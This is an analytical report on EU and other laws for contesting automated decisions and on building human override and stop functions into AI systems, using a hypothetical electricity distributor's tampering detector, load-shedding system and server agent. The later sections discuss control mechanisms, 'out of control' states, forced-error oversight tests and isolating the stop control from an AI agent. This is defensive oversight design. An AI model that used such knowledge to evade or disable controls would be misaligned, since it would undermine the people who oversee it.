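The Court ruled that a company cannot refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret, but it need not reveal the secret to the customer. It may have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

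For System A, a good explanation would name the months in which recorded use fell, the level the program predicted and the change that would have kept the household below the threshold. The household could then reply that the house was empty in those months. Saying only "our algorithm detected irregular use" would be too little, and the model's source code would be useless to most households. The distributor may fear that a detailed explanation will teach thieves how to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but under the ruling it is for the authority or the court to weigh, and it does not justify giving the household no explanation.

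### Why Article 86 of the AI Act seldom helps

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

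Unlike Article 22, this right still applies if an employee made the final decision with the system's help. But Article 86 expressly excludes systems listed under the Annex III entry for critical infrastructure. If System B is high-risk, the Act will require that staff be able to override it, but a customer who loses power will have no right under the Act to learn why. System A is probably not high-risk, so Article 86 does not cover its decisions either.

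Two plausible reasons for the exclusion are that load shedding normally affects a whole district for technical reasons, and that a detailed account of which lines the system drops first could help an attacker. These reasons justify limiting the detail of an explanation better than they justify withholding it entirely. Article 86 requires an explanation of only the main elements of a decision, and residents whose district loses power in every shortage have a fair interest in knowing those.

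The exclusion also leaves a gap between the two laws. If an employee of the distributor seriously considers an AI tool's advice and then disconnects a household, Article 22 does not apply because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 does not apply because the tool is either outside the high-risk class or within the excluded entry. The household can still ask for a copy of its personal data under the GDPR, but neither article entitles it to an explanation or review of the decision.

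In Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), a dispute over automatically generated mobile phone bills, a Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice how far Article 86 extends. It asks whether a customer can demand an understandable explanation of the billing algorithm and whether courts can order the company to disclose the source code. The case was still pending in October 2025. Article 86 seems a weak basis for the customer's claim because a billing program does not fit easily into any of the Annex III classes.

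### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 gives more extensive rights to people who work through digital labour platforms. These rights matter to some infrastructure operators, such as a telecoms company that finds freelance technicians through an app.

Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The GDPR would let a platform automate such a decision if it could show that automation was necessary for the contract, but the directive removes that option.

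Article 11 sets out what happens when a worker challenges a decision:

- The platform must explain, without undue delay, any decision that an automated system took or supported, and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss it.
- If it restricts, suspends or terminates an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day on which the decision takes effect.
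- If the worker asks for a review, it must send a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or ceasing to use it.

The directive covers decisions that an automated system "took or supported", so a platform cannot avoid the review by placing an employee at the end of the process. This closes much of the gap in Article 22. The two-week deadline is also more useful than the GDPR's one-month deadline. The distributor could adopt both the wider scope and the shorter deadline for System A, although the directive does not apply to its customers.

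Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a platform's exact obligations depend on the legislation in each country where its workers are. An operator that uses a platform should check whether that legislation is in force before relying on these rights in a contract.

### Why Systems B and C mostly escape

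Article 22 protects people against decisions about them. System B, which sheds load when a line approaches overload, makes decisions about lines and substations. A household that loses power with the rest of its district is significantly affected, but the system has not evaluated the household or used its personal data to select it.

The answer would change if System B began to choose individual homes to disconnect, which smart meters make possible. It might, for example, cut off those with the highest use. The system would then be using personal data to make a decision about each household, and the distributor would need an exception, probably in national law. Prior human approval would still be impossible in the few seconds available. An engineer who adds this feature to keep power on at a hospital or in a traffic system should therefore involve the company's data protection staff at the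 design stage.

Most of the 2,000 daily changes that System C, the AI agent, makes to servers do not concern any person either, but a few might. If the agent locked a technician's account because of unusual activity, and the technician could not work or earn until somebody restored it, the case would begin to resemble Uber's deactivations. A lockout that lasted a week and cost the technician a week's pay would probably be significant, though one of ten minutes hardly would be. The distributor can avoid the problem by letting the agent impose only a short precautionary block and requiring an employee to decide whether to extend it.

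### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The present text starts from a person's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new version would instead start by allowing such decisions when one of those three conditions applies. It would also loosen the contract exception. According to Recital 38, a company could use a fully automated decision even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces this recital in its comparison with the Commission's proposal.

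The Commission said it wanted greater legal certainty. A human could make almost any decision that a company automates, so if that alone meant that automation was not necessary for a contract, the contract exception would hardly ever apply. Industry groups welcomed the change for this reason and saw it as a guard against overly broad readings of the law. The proposal would have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

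Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, by contrast, the test is whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same goal, and a human decision may be such a method. The Commission's recital keeps a duty to choose the less intrusive option, but only among equally effective automated solutions. Under the recital, the distributor would no longer have to explain why its staff could not check System A's 300 daily cases. It would still have to show that the disconnection was necessary for a contract with the household, but the cost of ten employees would stop being an obstacle to full automation.

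European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil society groups, also opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. The objection to the looser necessity test is persuasive. The change from a right to a conditional permission seems less important by itself, because a rule that allows something only under certain conditions still forbids it otherwise. But that change could matter in court, since judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

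Another part of the package would have affected automated decisions indirectly, by narrowing the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not count as personal for a company that could not identify the people concerned. An analytics firm that received meter readings without names could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its tampering scores, which would have undermined the protection that SCHUFA created. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the new definition in a joint opinion (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

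The member states soon moved away from both ideas. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Recital 38 of a later draft restated the individual's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR simplifications that remained in its text, none of which concerned automated decisions.

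On 21 October 2026, the member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating mandate. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the last round of changes to the GDPR part added a study of the burden on small companies. White's summary of the mandate mentions no change to Article 22, so the Council has probably kept the present article, perhaps with a recital to clarify it. A recital could not by itself loosen the contract exception.

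The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that two parliamentary committees have produced a draft report. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy organisation noyb considers that 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments would weaken privacy. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. Parliament could still support the Commission's version of Article 22, which would bring the looser test back into the negotiations.

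The current Article 22 applies until a final text takes effect. If the distributor lets System A disconnect households automatically because it expects a looser contract exception, it risks acting unlawfully in the meantime, and the exception may never change. The distributor complies with either version of Article 22 if trained staff examine each case before disconnection and can refuse to disconnect.

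## Contest rights outside the EU, and a review procedure that meets them

Other jurisdictions also let people challenge automated decisions, but they differ on which decisions people can challenge and whether a human has to decide the case again. The UK's current rules have applied since 5 February 2026. California's and Colorado's start on 1 January 2027. Brazil's data protection law has applied since 2020, and China's since 2021.

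| Law | Who may contest | Which decisions | When | Must a human decide again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone the decision concerns | Significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards | Yes, on request |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | Consumers dealing with a business that the state's privacy law covers | Decisions in five fields, made without human involvement | Beforehand by opting out, or afterwards by appeal | On appeal, yes; after an opt-out, the business uses another process |
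| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | Adverse decisions in seven fields that a system materially influenced | Afterwards | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Anyone whose interests the decision affects | Decisions based solely on automated processing | Afterwards | No |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The individual concerned | Automated decisions with a major effect on their rights and interests | No time stated | The individual can refuse a decision made only by automated means |

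### The UK's four safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The UK no longer requires an exception for most fully automated decisions with significant effects, but the company must provide four safeguards: informing the person about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so the old article still applies to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

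A British distributor that ran System A, which disconnects households for suspected meter tampering, would no longer have to show that automation was necessary for a contract. But, as in the EU, it would face stricter conditions if the system used health data. Article 22B also bars companies from justifying fully automated significant decisions with the UK's new "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, including crime prevention, for which companies need not weigh their interests against those of the people affected. The distributor would therefore need another legal basis, probably ordinary legitimate interests, and would have to do that weighing.

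The four safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act leaves this phrase largely undefined, though ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes a test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this test, a trained person should review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks are insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked.

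Under the draft, a program that applies a rule a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. A distributor would have a weak argument that System A does the same by applying a threshold, because the system evaluates personal data when it compares each household's readings with that household's expected use. The ICO also lists access to essential private services among the effects that can make a decision significant.

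Companies often misjudge whether a person is making the decision. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but that the ICO found often no person was meaningfully involved. An employer that makes this mistake is unlikely to offer rejected candidates a way to contest the result, because it believes a human has already decided.

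The ICO consulted on the draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. In a report dated 13 November, it still described its work on automated decision-making as forthcoming, so operators should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

### California and Colorado

In California, a business must either let consumers opt out of the automated decision and use an alternative process for them, or let them appeal afterwards to a human with the authority to overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt. The regulations do not apply if a person who can interpret the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

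Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act is narrower, but it covers decisions that a system "materially influences" even if an employee makes them. It therefore covers cases that Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does not.

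Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the system's role and the consumer's rights. The consumer can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines more precisely than the UK legislation does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

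But the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act sets no deadline for completing it. A company that makes thousands of small decisions could argue that individual reviews cost too much, although it may also make the most errors. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

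The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and published an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

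Both states cover finance, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services, but neither lists household electricity. A city-owned utility in Colorado might count as an essential government service, but the act doesn't define that term. The act also exempts technologies used for fraud prevention, which may include System A, and those used for "system reliability", which probably include System B, the program that sheds load to prevent overloads. A household that System A wrongly disconnected in Denver or Los Angeles would therefore probably have to rely on utility regulation or its contract.

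### Brazil and China

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that profile them as consumers or borrowers. The 2018 text required a natural person to carry out the review, but Brazil removed that requirement in 2019, so a company may now automate the review. The company must explain its criteria on request but may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

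China's Article 24 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse to let a company make such a decision by automated means alone. The article does not set out an appeal or specify whether a refusal undoes a decision the company has already carried out.

### Receiving a challenge, and suspending the decision

For an operator, a single procedure that follows the strictest rule at every step is simpler than a separate one for each country. The hypothetical distributor's procedure might deal with a family that installs solar panels in May and starts buying much less electricity from the grid. System A classifies the drop as tampering and disconnects the house on a Monday morning in June. The panels cannot power the house, because ordinary solar inverters shut down when the grid supply fails.

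The procedure starts with notice, which the distributor can send before or after the disconnection. Advance notice lets the family object while the power is still on. It also gives a real thief time to remove the evidence, though the distributor already holds the meter readings. A few days' notice is the better default unless there are signs of danger.

The notice should also give reasons specific to the household. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that repeating the general description in a privacy notice is not enough, and that the company must explain how to challenge the decision. If the notice states that purchases from the grid have fallen by 60% since May, the family will probably think of the panels at once. Kerry Thornhill asks for similarly specific reasons, and for records of what reviewers considered, in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment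 on Colorado's rules.

Notices can also fail for practical reasons. An email may not reach a home whose router has no power, and a letter to the account holder may go to a landlord. The distributor should use at least two channels and address one notice to the occupants.

The distributor chooses how much to require of a customer before it accepts a challenge. An online form that asks for a customer number is cheap to process but shuts out people who have no internet access or account. A telephone line costs more, and staff may record the family's call as an ordinary power cut. The ICO observes that people may exercise their rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a decision all at once, so the family should not need any special wording. The one-month deadline runs from the day the company receives the request, even if the call centre takes a week to forward it.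 In the UK, the same call may also fall under the statutory rules for data protection complaints, which began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

The distributor must then decide whether to restore power while it reviews the case. Neither the UK's Article 22C nor Colorado's act suspends a decision when someone contests it. In California, a consumer who opts out in time can prevent an automated decision, but an appeal comes after the decision. In the UK and the EU, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can ask the company to restrict use of the data while it checks them. That might prevent another disconnection based on the same readings, but it does not clearly oblige anyone to restore power. UK ministers could add such a duty under Article 22D, which allows them to require further safeguards.

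Until they do, the operator has to set its own rule. The main objection to automatic suspension is that guilty customers will contest too, just to keep their power on. The cost of this depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a household uses 10 kWh a day at €0.30 per kWh. Reconnecting a thief costs the distributor €6 in a two-day review and €42 in a two-week one. If all 285 guilty households among a day's 300 flags contested, the distributor would lose €1,710 with two-day reviews and nearly €12,000 with two-week reviews. So a distributor that reviews quickly can afford to reconnect everyone who objects.

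Safety is a stronger reason to refuse, since a bypassed meter can cause a fire or an electric shock. If the data or a neighbour's report suggests dangerous wiring, the distributor should send an electrician the same day and reconnect if the wiring is safe. It should not treat every suspicion of theft as a danger, because the safety exception would then cover all of System A's cases. In the example, nothing suggests unsafe wiring, so the family gets its power back within an hour of calling.

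### The reviewer, the evidence and the reasons

The reviewer needs the authority to change the result. UK guidance and Colorado's act both require this, but an organisation can grant the authority on paper and withhold it in practice. For example, the reviewer may have to ask the department that runs System A to send the reconnection command, and that department may have a target for recovered revenue. The distributor should let the reviewer send the command directly. If it wants a second opinion on expensive cases, it can get one after the supply is restored.

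The distributor then has to decide what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who gets only the score and a graph of falling use will probably accept System A's result, since both point to tampering. The ICO's draft calls for access to all the relevant data the system used and requires the reviewer to consider anything the person adds. The family sends the installer's certificate, and the distributor's own connections department has a form registering the panels, but System A never used that form. The reviewer should search such records before asking the family for proof, and read them before seeing the score.

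The distributor should also bear the burden of proof, because it made the accusation and can test it. Even a household that can show it has solar panels can hardly prove that nobody has ever touched the meter. If the evidence remains unclear, the distributor should inspect the meter and keep the power on in the meantime.

After the review, the household should get reasons that answer its objection. A reply such as "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" doesn't show that anyone opened the file. An adequate refusal would explain, for instance, that the panels account for the lower use on sunny days but not for the nights when the meter recorded no use. The ICO advises companies to record how the reviewer assessed the decision, and that record makes such an explanation easier to write.

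The letter should also name an outside body that can take the case further. That route may be slow. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action. For a household without power, an energy ombudsman or regulator may be a better choice if it can order a reconnection.

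### Repairing the harm and correcting the system

When the reviewer finds for the family, the distributor should at least make the interim reconnection permanent and confirm with the family that the power is on. It should also refund any reconnection fee, pay for spoiled food and correct whatever it told the family's electricity retailer. The UK and Colorado provisions on human review do not mention compensation, so the procedure has to provide for it, though the family may have a claim under other law.

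The review also has to remove the suspicion itself. Colorado's act requires companies to correct inaccurate personal data but not "opinions, predictions, scores", so a company can fix the facts and keep a score calculated from the old ones. System A would have a similar problem because the family still buys little electricity, and if nobody records the reason, the system may flag the house again the next night. The reviewer should be able to exempt the household from further action on the same evidence.

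The last step is to decide when individual errors require a change to the system. The ICO recommends analysing the outcomes of reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault. Waiting for many reversals can take too long, because some people never contest a wrong decision. Suppose solar panels cause three of System A's 15 wrong disconnections a day, and one family in three objects. The distributor would see about 30 of these errors a month and miss another 60.

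One confirmed case is enough to justify a search for similar ones, because otherwise the distributor will keep paying for reviews of the same mistake. The distributor can compare its register of solar panels with the list of disconnected homes, and reconnect any home that appears on both without waiting for a complaint. Until engineers add the register to System A's data, an employee should check every flagged house that has panels before the system can disconnect it.

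### Two weeks without power

The same family could go through a procedure that looks acceptable in an audit but has no interim reconnection:

- On day 0, System A disconnects the house and the distributor posts a letter.
- On day 3, the letter arrives and the family calls.
- On day 5, the call centre forwards the challenge.
- On day 8, a reviewer opens the case and asks for proof of the panels.
- On day 10, the family sends the certificate.
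- On day 13, the reviewer decides in the family's favour.
- On day 14, the power comes back on.

The distributor gave notice, heard the family, assigned a reviewer with real authority and reversed the decision. It finished 11 days after receiving the challenge, within the UK's one-month limit, and would also have met Colorado's 30-day limit for notice if that act applied. It would count the case as a successful challenge in its statistics. By the time it reversed the decision, the family had spent two weeks without refrigeration or hot water, and a parent who works from home may have lost two weeks' pay. The reviewer may have spent half an hour on the case, which would make nearly all of the delay waiting time.

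A regulator could still object to a two-week delay. UK guidance requires companies to act "without undue delay" and within one month at most, and two weeks may be undue when a remote command to a smart meter can restore power. The ICO also advises companies to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects of a decision within a certain time. But neither statement sets the distributor a deadline in hours, and a regulator would probably examine the case long after the power was back on.

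The delay also increases the number of households without power at once, which a single case file doesn't show. If all 15 households that System A wrongly disconnects each day contested and waited 14 days, about 210 would be without power at any given time. If the distributor reconnected them within a day, the number would be about 15.

An operator should therefore set its own deadlines according to how quickly the harm grows. For System A, the distributor could restore power within an hour of a challenge, unless there are signs of danger, and finish the review within two working days. Neither deadline helps a household that never manages to get in touch, so the distributor also needs to give notice before it disconnects anyone.

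## Building in the power to override and stop an AI system

Staff can stop a program that is cutting off one district after another only if its designers gave them a way to do so before it went into use. A review procedure cannot stop it, because review corrects a wrong disconnection after a household objects. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply a way to stop them. The hypothetical distributor would need one for System B, which sheds load when a line approaches overload, if that system uses AI and counts as high-risk.

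### What the controls have to achieve

The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's consolidated text. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, with suitable screens, alarms and controls. Testing before sale is not enough by itself. A daily report is enough only if the response to a harm can wait until the next day.

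Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other safeguards. The designer of System B therefore has to list the ways the system could still harm people and work out which of them a person could prevent. The list must include reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a maintenance crew leaving System B in automatic mode while working on a sensor. Paragraph 2 does not cover lost revenue, so Article 14 does not require a control that protects only the distributor's income.

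### Matching the controls to the risk

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". System B needs a fast stop because it acts by itself. A demand forecast may use the same data, but it doesn't need a fast stop because an engineer reads it before acting. Context can matter as much as autonomy. If the distributor moves System B from a rural network to a city with two hospitals, the same mistake could hurt more people, and somebody may have to watch the system at all hours.

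A provider cannot use a system's autonomy to justify weak oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks and governance around it must be. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and it is wary of systems in which people can only step in afterwards.

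That advice suits AESIA's two examples, an insulin pump whose doses a doctor confirms and a program that proposes aid for families, but not System B, which has only seconds to act. The draft European standard on human oversight appears more flexible. Its table of contents, which DIN published, lists retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring as separate categories of measure. Retrospective review might be enough for a tool that advises on next year's repairs, but System B would need alerts and continuous monitoring.

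### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The provider has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system. It builds some of them in "when technically feasible" and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. A manual that told the distributor only to "ensure human oversight" would not identify any measure. AESIA suggests roughly this division:

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
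|---|---|---|
| Screens and alarms | Supplies the interface and its manual | Uses the interface to monitor the live system |
| Level of autonomy | Builds the mechanisms that each level needs | Chooses the level and writes the procedure for it |
| Interruption | Builds and documents the mechanism | Includes it in the operating procedure |
| Automation bias | Supplies a mode that produces deliberate errors | Uses that mode in tests and training |
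| Governance | Supplies guides | Adapts them to its own organisation |

Article 14 allows "either one or both" types of measure, but the provider of System B would find it hard to defend leaving everything to the deployer. The distributor can put controllers on duty around the clock, but it cannot easily add a stop function if the provider's software sends encrypted commands straight to the switches. The draft standard has clauses on the conditions for deployer-implemented measures and on limits to the remaining risk, which suggests that its drafters want to restrict what providers can leave to deployers.

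A well-built control is of little use if the deployer's working conditions discourage people from using it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that deployers decide how much time reviewers have and how to measure their productivity. It recommends that the contract and governance rules specify who may pause the system and how quickly they can do so.

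The distributor, as the deployer, also needs a stop function to meet its own obligations. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, a deployer's tasks include suspending use of a system when risks or malfunctions arise. A distributor cannot suspend System B safely without another way to run its network, so it should arrange a fallback before it buys the system.

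### Turning the five abilities into design features

Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Under point (a), they must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to detect anomalies. For System B, the provider would build in a screen that shows each line's reading beside an independent measurement and warns when the two disagree. The provider would also list the conditions in which it has never tested the program. A green light that shows only that the program is running would not meet the requirement, because System B can run normally on readings from a broken sensor.

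Point (b) concerns automation bias. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can see whether staff notice them. For example, System B might propose, in a simulator, to cut off a district because of one impossible reading. A warning against overreliance in the manual would be a weak substitute, as would a screen that lets staff accept the system's proposal with one click but requires a written reason to reject it.

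AESIA confines forced errors to test environments, since a planted error in live operation could lead to a real one. This is sensible for an electricity network, but controllers who know they are being tested probably watch more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift. The distributor should therefore treat a good result as an upper estimate of their vigilance.

Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, use language suited to the reader, and show what would have changed the result. System B could display: "Line 14 is at 104% of its limit. Cutting off District 3 would reduce this to 91%. The calculation depends on sensor 22." A controller who knows that a crew is repairing sensor 22 can act on that message, but would have nothing to check if the display showed only "Network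 risk: 0.87".

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These powers need separate controls in a system that acts by itself:

- Not using System B means running the network without it, for instance during planned maintenance.
- Disregarding an output requires a way to hold the action back, since System B will otherwise carry it out.
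- Overriding it means replacing its choice of district with another.
- Reversing it means reconnecting a district that System B has already cut off.

A compliant design lets the controller close a switch that System B opened and keeps it closed until the controller releases it. In a non-compliant design, the controller closes the switch, but System B still calculates an overload and opens it again ten seconds later. Each command works when tested on its own, but the controller has no lasting control over the switch.

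Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that blocks System B's commands and leaves simpler protection running could comply, but cutting power to the system's server would not if it left a district without electricity halfway through a switching sequence.

Article 14(5) requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which would apply if the distributor used cameras to identify intruders by matching their faces against a database. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

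### Whether a provider may leave an ability out

The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". On one reading, a provider may omit an ability that makes no sense for its system. For example, nobody can reverse an outage after it has spoiled a patient's medicine, and no controller can approve an action that must happen within two seconds. On a stricter reading, every system must support all five abilities, and the phrase affects only how elaborate the features have to be.

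The more flexible reading fits the words better, and the draft standard supports it with a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. But the phrase does not weaken paragraph 1, which still requires oversight to be effective. If a provider omits one power, it should explain why and strengthen another. System B's provider could justify the lack of prior approval by building in a fast stop and a limit on how many districts the program may cut off. Expense alone would be a poor reason to omit the stop, given the harm a malfunction could do.

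The provider makes this judgement first and often alone. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own conformity, so no outside body has to examine the stop function before sale. VDE notes that the technical documentation must contain an assessment of the oversight measures. A distributor negotiating a purchase can ask for that assessment and should look in particular for any ability the provider considered inappropriate.

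### What the technical standards add

Article 14 does not explain how to build a controllable system. Much of the vocabulary for doing so comes from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A system is controllable if it can present its state to a controller and can accept and carry out instructions that move it to another state. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

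TS 8200 allows a controller to be a human or "another external agent", whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight by natural persons. A second program that supervises an AI system could therefore satisfy TS 8200 even if no person could stop either of them. An auditor who receives a TS 8200 test report should check who or what controlled the system during the tests.

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Uncertain states count as unsafe. The definition separates safety from correct operation. A program that wrongly blocks a loan has failed, but it may still be in a safe state. System B could follow its specification exactly and still be unsafe if it cut off districts because of false readings. TS 8200 also warns that the designers of a deep learning system can never be sure they have identified all its states.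 Any state that System B's designers did not anticipate should therefore trigger the fallback.

Control is transferred when one controller releases a system's "control points" and another takes them over. Control points are the parts of a system through which someone can act on it, such as a switch or a software function. The transfer does not change what the system is doing, so the new controller still has to give a command. ISO/IEC calls for the transfer to happen within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity, with minimal interruption. The introduction and definitions in its document don't give a limit in seconds, since a reasonable time depends on how fast harm develops.

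The specification also describes an "out of control" state, in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because communication has broken down. A stop function that only sends the program an instruction to halt would not work in that state.

ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), will extend TS 8200. It reached the draft stage in November 2025, and DIN took comments until 16 February 2026. In July, Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

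A purchase contract that requires "conformity with prEN 18229-1" may no longer cover a stop function, because the committee has divided that draft European standard into three parts. AESIA's guide and VDE's article, which predate the split, both refer to prEN 18229-1 as a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft of Part 1 that went to members of the European standards body CEN for comment in May 2026 covers only logging, and Portail Qualité lists human oversight as prEN 18229-3.

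The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the October update, only the quality-management standard had appeared. A provider designing System B now can borrow ideas from TS 8200 and the European draft, but neither creates a presumption of compliance with Article 14.

### A stop function for System B

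The stop function should prevent System B from operating switches while leaving the electricity network and its protective relays running. System B's measurements can stay on the screen, clearly marked as advice. The block should sit in a separate device between System B and the switches so that it works even if the program has stopped responding.

The timing of a stop needs care. Suppose System B is moving a district from one line to another, and has opened the old connection but not yet closed the new one. An immediate halt would leave the district without power. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. The transfer should be atomic in this sense, so the separate device should either complete it or restore the old connection before blocking further commands. The device should also cancel any pending order to cut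 off another district. If the overload that System B identified is real, the fallback will have to deal with it.

#### The fallback

System B's safe state, a frozen network with the relays still working, is safe only for a limited time. Suppose controllers stop System B at 3 p.m., when the busiest line is at 80% of its limit, and rising demand adds five percentage points an hour. The line will reach its limit at 7 p.m., so the frozen network becomes dangerous after about four hours. The screen should show the remaining time and update it as demand changes.

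Controllers then have to rearrange the network by hand before the time runs out. If they cannot, a simple program without AI should shed load according to fixed thresholds. This program is cruder than System B and may cut off more customers than necessary, but controllers can predict what it will do. If it uses the same sensors as System B, it must also check a second measurement. Otherwise, the faulty reading that led controllers to press stop could trigger the fallback too. The relays still protect the lines as a last safeguard.

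#### Who may trigger it

Any controller on duty, acting alone, should be able to stop System B without permission or a written reason, because a delayed stop may leave thousands of people without power, while a needless one means some hours of harder work and perhaps a less efficient network. The separate device should also block System B automatically if the program stops responding or its readings conflict with independent measurements.

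Making the stop easy to trigger creates a security risk. An attacker who could trigger it during a heatwave would remove a layer of protection when the network most needed it. The control should therefore be a physical one inside the control room, with no internet connection, and System C, the agent that maintains the servers, should have no access to it. The provider's support staff may recommend a stop by telephone but should not be able to cancel one.

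#### How long the handover takes

A stop prevents further harm only if the controller can notice the problem, decide what to do and block the system before its next harmful action. Suppose that a broken sensor causes System B to cut off one district every four minutes. An alarm signals conflicting readings after one minute, the controller takes two minutes to check them, and the block takes five seconds. The controller stops the system after 3 minutes and 5 seconds, when one district has lost power but before a second is cut off.

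Without the alarm, the controller might not learn of the fault until customers called after ten minutes. The block would take effect the same two minutes and five seconds later, just after the fourth district lost power. A test that measures only the button would not show this difference, because the button would be equally fast in both cases.

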